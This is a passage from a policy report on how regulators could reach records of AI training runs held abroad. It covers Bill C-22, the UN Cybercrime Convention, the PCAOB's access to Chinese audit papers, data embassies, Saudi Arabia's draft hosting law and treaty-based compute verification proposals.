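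The Senate passed the bill with amendments on 3 December 2026, by 58 votes to 6, so it has returned to the House of Commons and is not yet law. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, reports that the government opposes the most important amendment, which would require ministers to be satisfied that each duty they impose on providers under the bill's second part is necessary and proportionate. That part concerns building the means of access. Senators rejected, by 49 votes to 13, an amendment that would have barred the government from using it to make providers decrypt information. The final text may therefore affect Canadian data centres that offer customer-held keys. The bill's first part covers foreign requests and, according to Mondaq's *Bill C‑22*, largely carries over the cross-border measures of an earlier bill.

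The UN Convention against Cybercrime is potentially the widest of these agreements. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. States that join must help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no computer was involved. In practice, this is mutual legal assistance for countries that have no treaty with each other, and it does not let police request data directly from a foreign provider. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and does not appear to have them yet.

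| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | What it could deliver in the hospital case | Would AI oversight qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance treaties | In force between many states | Any training records the host state's law allows | No, without a suspected crime |
| CLOUD Act agreements | UK and Australia; talks with the EU and Canada | Saved models, code and records of chip use | No |
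| Second Additional Protocol | Requires five ratifications to take effect | Customer's identity, payment details, traffic data | No |
| Bill C-22 | Before the House of Commons again | Customer's identity and transmission data, if the company agrees | No, without a suspected offence |
| UN convention | Requires 40 ratifications to take effect | Any electronic evidence, on request to the host state | No |

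A legislature could change the last column by making it a crime to lie about a training run. If Britain made a false declaration punishable by three years in prison, the offence could support an order under its agreement with the United States. A treaty request to Switzerland would probably still fail unless Switzerland had a comparable offence. A regulator would also still need a suspect before it could request records.

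### How US inspectors gained access to Chinese audit papers

American regulators have already spent years trying to get business records out of a country that forbade their release. Companies that sell shares in the United States need an independent auditor to check their accounts. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those auditors, including foreign ones. Its inspectors read audit papers, the auditors' records of what they checked and found.

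The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China kept it out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), China's securities regulator restricted access to audit papers in 2009, citing national security. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the board judged that China was giving it too little access, and the pilot stalled.

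In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. The count began in 2021, when the board formally found that China was obstructing it. Roughly 200 companies, together worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, faced a ban, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*.

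China signed a Statement of Protocol with the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) on 26 August 2022. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the board alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, and its inspectors can see complete audit papers, keep what they need, and question anyone who worked on the audit. For sensitive material, inspectors can read the unredacted papers under a "view only" procedure.

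The two governments described the deal differently. The protocol's text is secret, reportedly at China's request. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese officials said they would obtain and hand over the documents themselves, take part in the interviews, and apply China's data laws to the transfers. By their account, the board was using the approval channel under Chinese law, and China could present the inspections as cooperation between regulators.

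The board tested the terms before accepting that they worked. From September to November 2022, more than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by two firms, KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously closed to them, including those of large state-owned companies. PCAOB (2022) reports that the Chinese authorities redacted nothing and met both deadlines for transferring documents. In December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction. According to the South China Morning Post, China had never before let audit papers leave the mainland for inspection.

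The papers were worth reading. Seven of the eight audits had what the board called "unacceptable rates" of deficiencies, Nicodemus reports in Compliance Week.

Inspections have continued since then. The board has inspected the firms that audit 99% of US-listed Chinese companies by market value, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies*. But companies can also choose an auditor outside China. In the September 2025 speech *Financial Statement Auditors*, the PCAOB's acting chair said that most of the roughly 70 mainland companies that had listed in the United States that year used auditors outside China, and promised to look closely at them.

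US officials have become more suspicious of China's compliance. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that Chinese auditors would be one of the main issues for the PCAOB's new members, who will look into suspicions that China is gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October, the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the securities regulator's chairman in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board, and describes continued full access as the key to further cooperation. As of December 2026, the agreement still stands.

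### What the audit precedent offers AI regulators

The board gained access because Congress threatened companies that China wanted to protect. PCAOB (2022) credits the 2020 law, and the timing supports this, since years of negotiation had failed before the threat and China signed an agreement less than two years after it. AI regulators can make comparable threats. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, and the United States can cut off a data centre's supply of chips.

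The threat of losing a market is weaker against anyone who can do without it. Two weeks before the 2022 agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The companies with the most sensitive files could therefore avoid inspection by delisting. A military laboratory, a developer that sells only at home, or the group that attacked the hospitals could also ignore a ban on foreign sales.

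Carrying out such a threat also hurts the country that makes it. Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024), in *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*, argue that delisting may well harm the American investors the law is supposed to protect. Developers know that withdrawing a popular model would similarly harm European businesses that had built products on it.

The inspection terms transfer more easily. An AI inspector would need to choose which clusters and months to check, because a provider given the choice could offer an innocent customer's records. The "view only" procedure could suit a developer's code and model weights, which inspectors might examine at the provider's premises without taking a copy. Interviews would help explain gaps in the logs. The parties would also be sensible to keep the trial period, with difficult cases first, before declaring that access works.

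But audit papers exist because professional rules require auditors to document their work and keep the records. Auditors are also independent of the company, at least in principle, and must register with the board, which can punish them directly. A cloud provider has no such duty to document a customer's training run. Inspectors can still help investors by reading last year's audit, but a regulator that wants to stop a dangerous run needs information while the run is under way.

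Copying the audit system more closely would mean requiring providers or outside auditors to create a standard file on each large training run and open it to foreign inspectors. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may produce some such files, but the state has no arrangement for foreign regulators to read them.

### Data embassies

A host state can also agree that another country's law will apply to certain data in its territory. Estonia made the first well-known agreement of this kind with Luxembourg in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data centre, which Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonia's permission. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

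These "data embassies" protect a government's own records against disaster or attack at home. A government that trained a model in one would have full access to the training records, while everyone else would have less access. Canadian police, for example, could not expect Luxembourg to search the building for them.

Bahrain went further in 2018 with a law on foreign customers of its cloud providers. Broadly, if Bahrain has recognised a customer's home country under the law, that country's law governs the customer's data and its courts can send binding orders to the provider. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, contains three versions of this idea. In the first, a foreign government has a data centre for its own use. In the second, a company runs a data centre under a foreign state's law, based on an agreement between the two governments. In the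 third, a provider in Saudi Arabia hosts customers' content under the law of a designated foreign state. The draft does not appear to have become law as of December 2026.

Under the third version, if the developer in the hospital case had trained its model in Riyadh under Singaporean law, Singapore's courts could order the provider to produce the saved models, and Saudi courts would help enforce the order. The Canadian police would then have to persuade Singapore instead of Saudi Arabia. The outcome would depend largely on which law the customer had chosen, and a developer with something to hide would be unlikely to choose Canada's. The draft covers customers' content, so the power logs and invoices would probably remain under Saudi law.

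A country that exports chips could agree with the host country that the exporter's law will govern the usage records of any data centre that receives the chips. This would be most useful to a regulator if the two governments made it a condition of building the data centre. No state appears to have signed such an agreement.

### What verification proposals ask providers to record

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit or slow AI development, and each state would need a way to check that the others comply. Under these proposals, cloud providers and other chip owners would provide much more than the records they keep for billing.

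Proposed agreements usually start with an inventory of chips, including their locations and owners, that inspectors can compare with manufacturers' sales. Owners would then declare what they use large clusters for. Some proposals add the verifiable records described in the previous section, such as network fingerprints and snapshots of the model, so that inspectors can check the declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines such technical checks with whistleblowers and interviews, so that a state would have to defeat several independent methods to cheat.

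The strictest proposals apply these duties to small clusters. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. The Swiss run in the main example, at 10^26 operations, would be 100 times the 10^24 limit.

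At that size, the duties would fall on universities and small companies as well as the Seattle provider. The researchers chose a low threshold because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer operations, and a developer might split one run across many small clusters. A treaty limited to the largest data centres would be cheaper to enforce, but developers could evade it more easily.

No government appears to have adopted any of these verification schemes. The nearest official measures are the EU's documentation file, which the developer fills in itself, and the monthly US reports on chips sent to American-owned data centres in five countries. Neither gives a foreign inspector access to a cluster.

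A treaty would resolve part of the conflict with host-country law, because blocking laws generally allow disclosure through approved channels. Each state would still have to pass laws that bind private companies. In the United States, Congress would have to amend the Stored Communications Act before providers that serve the public could routinely show foreign inspectors the contents of customers' files, just as it had to pass the CLOUD Act before the United States could let British police have them.
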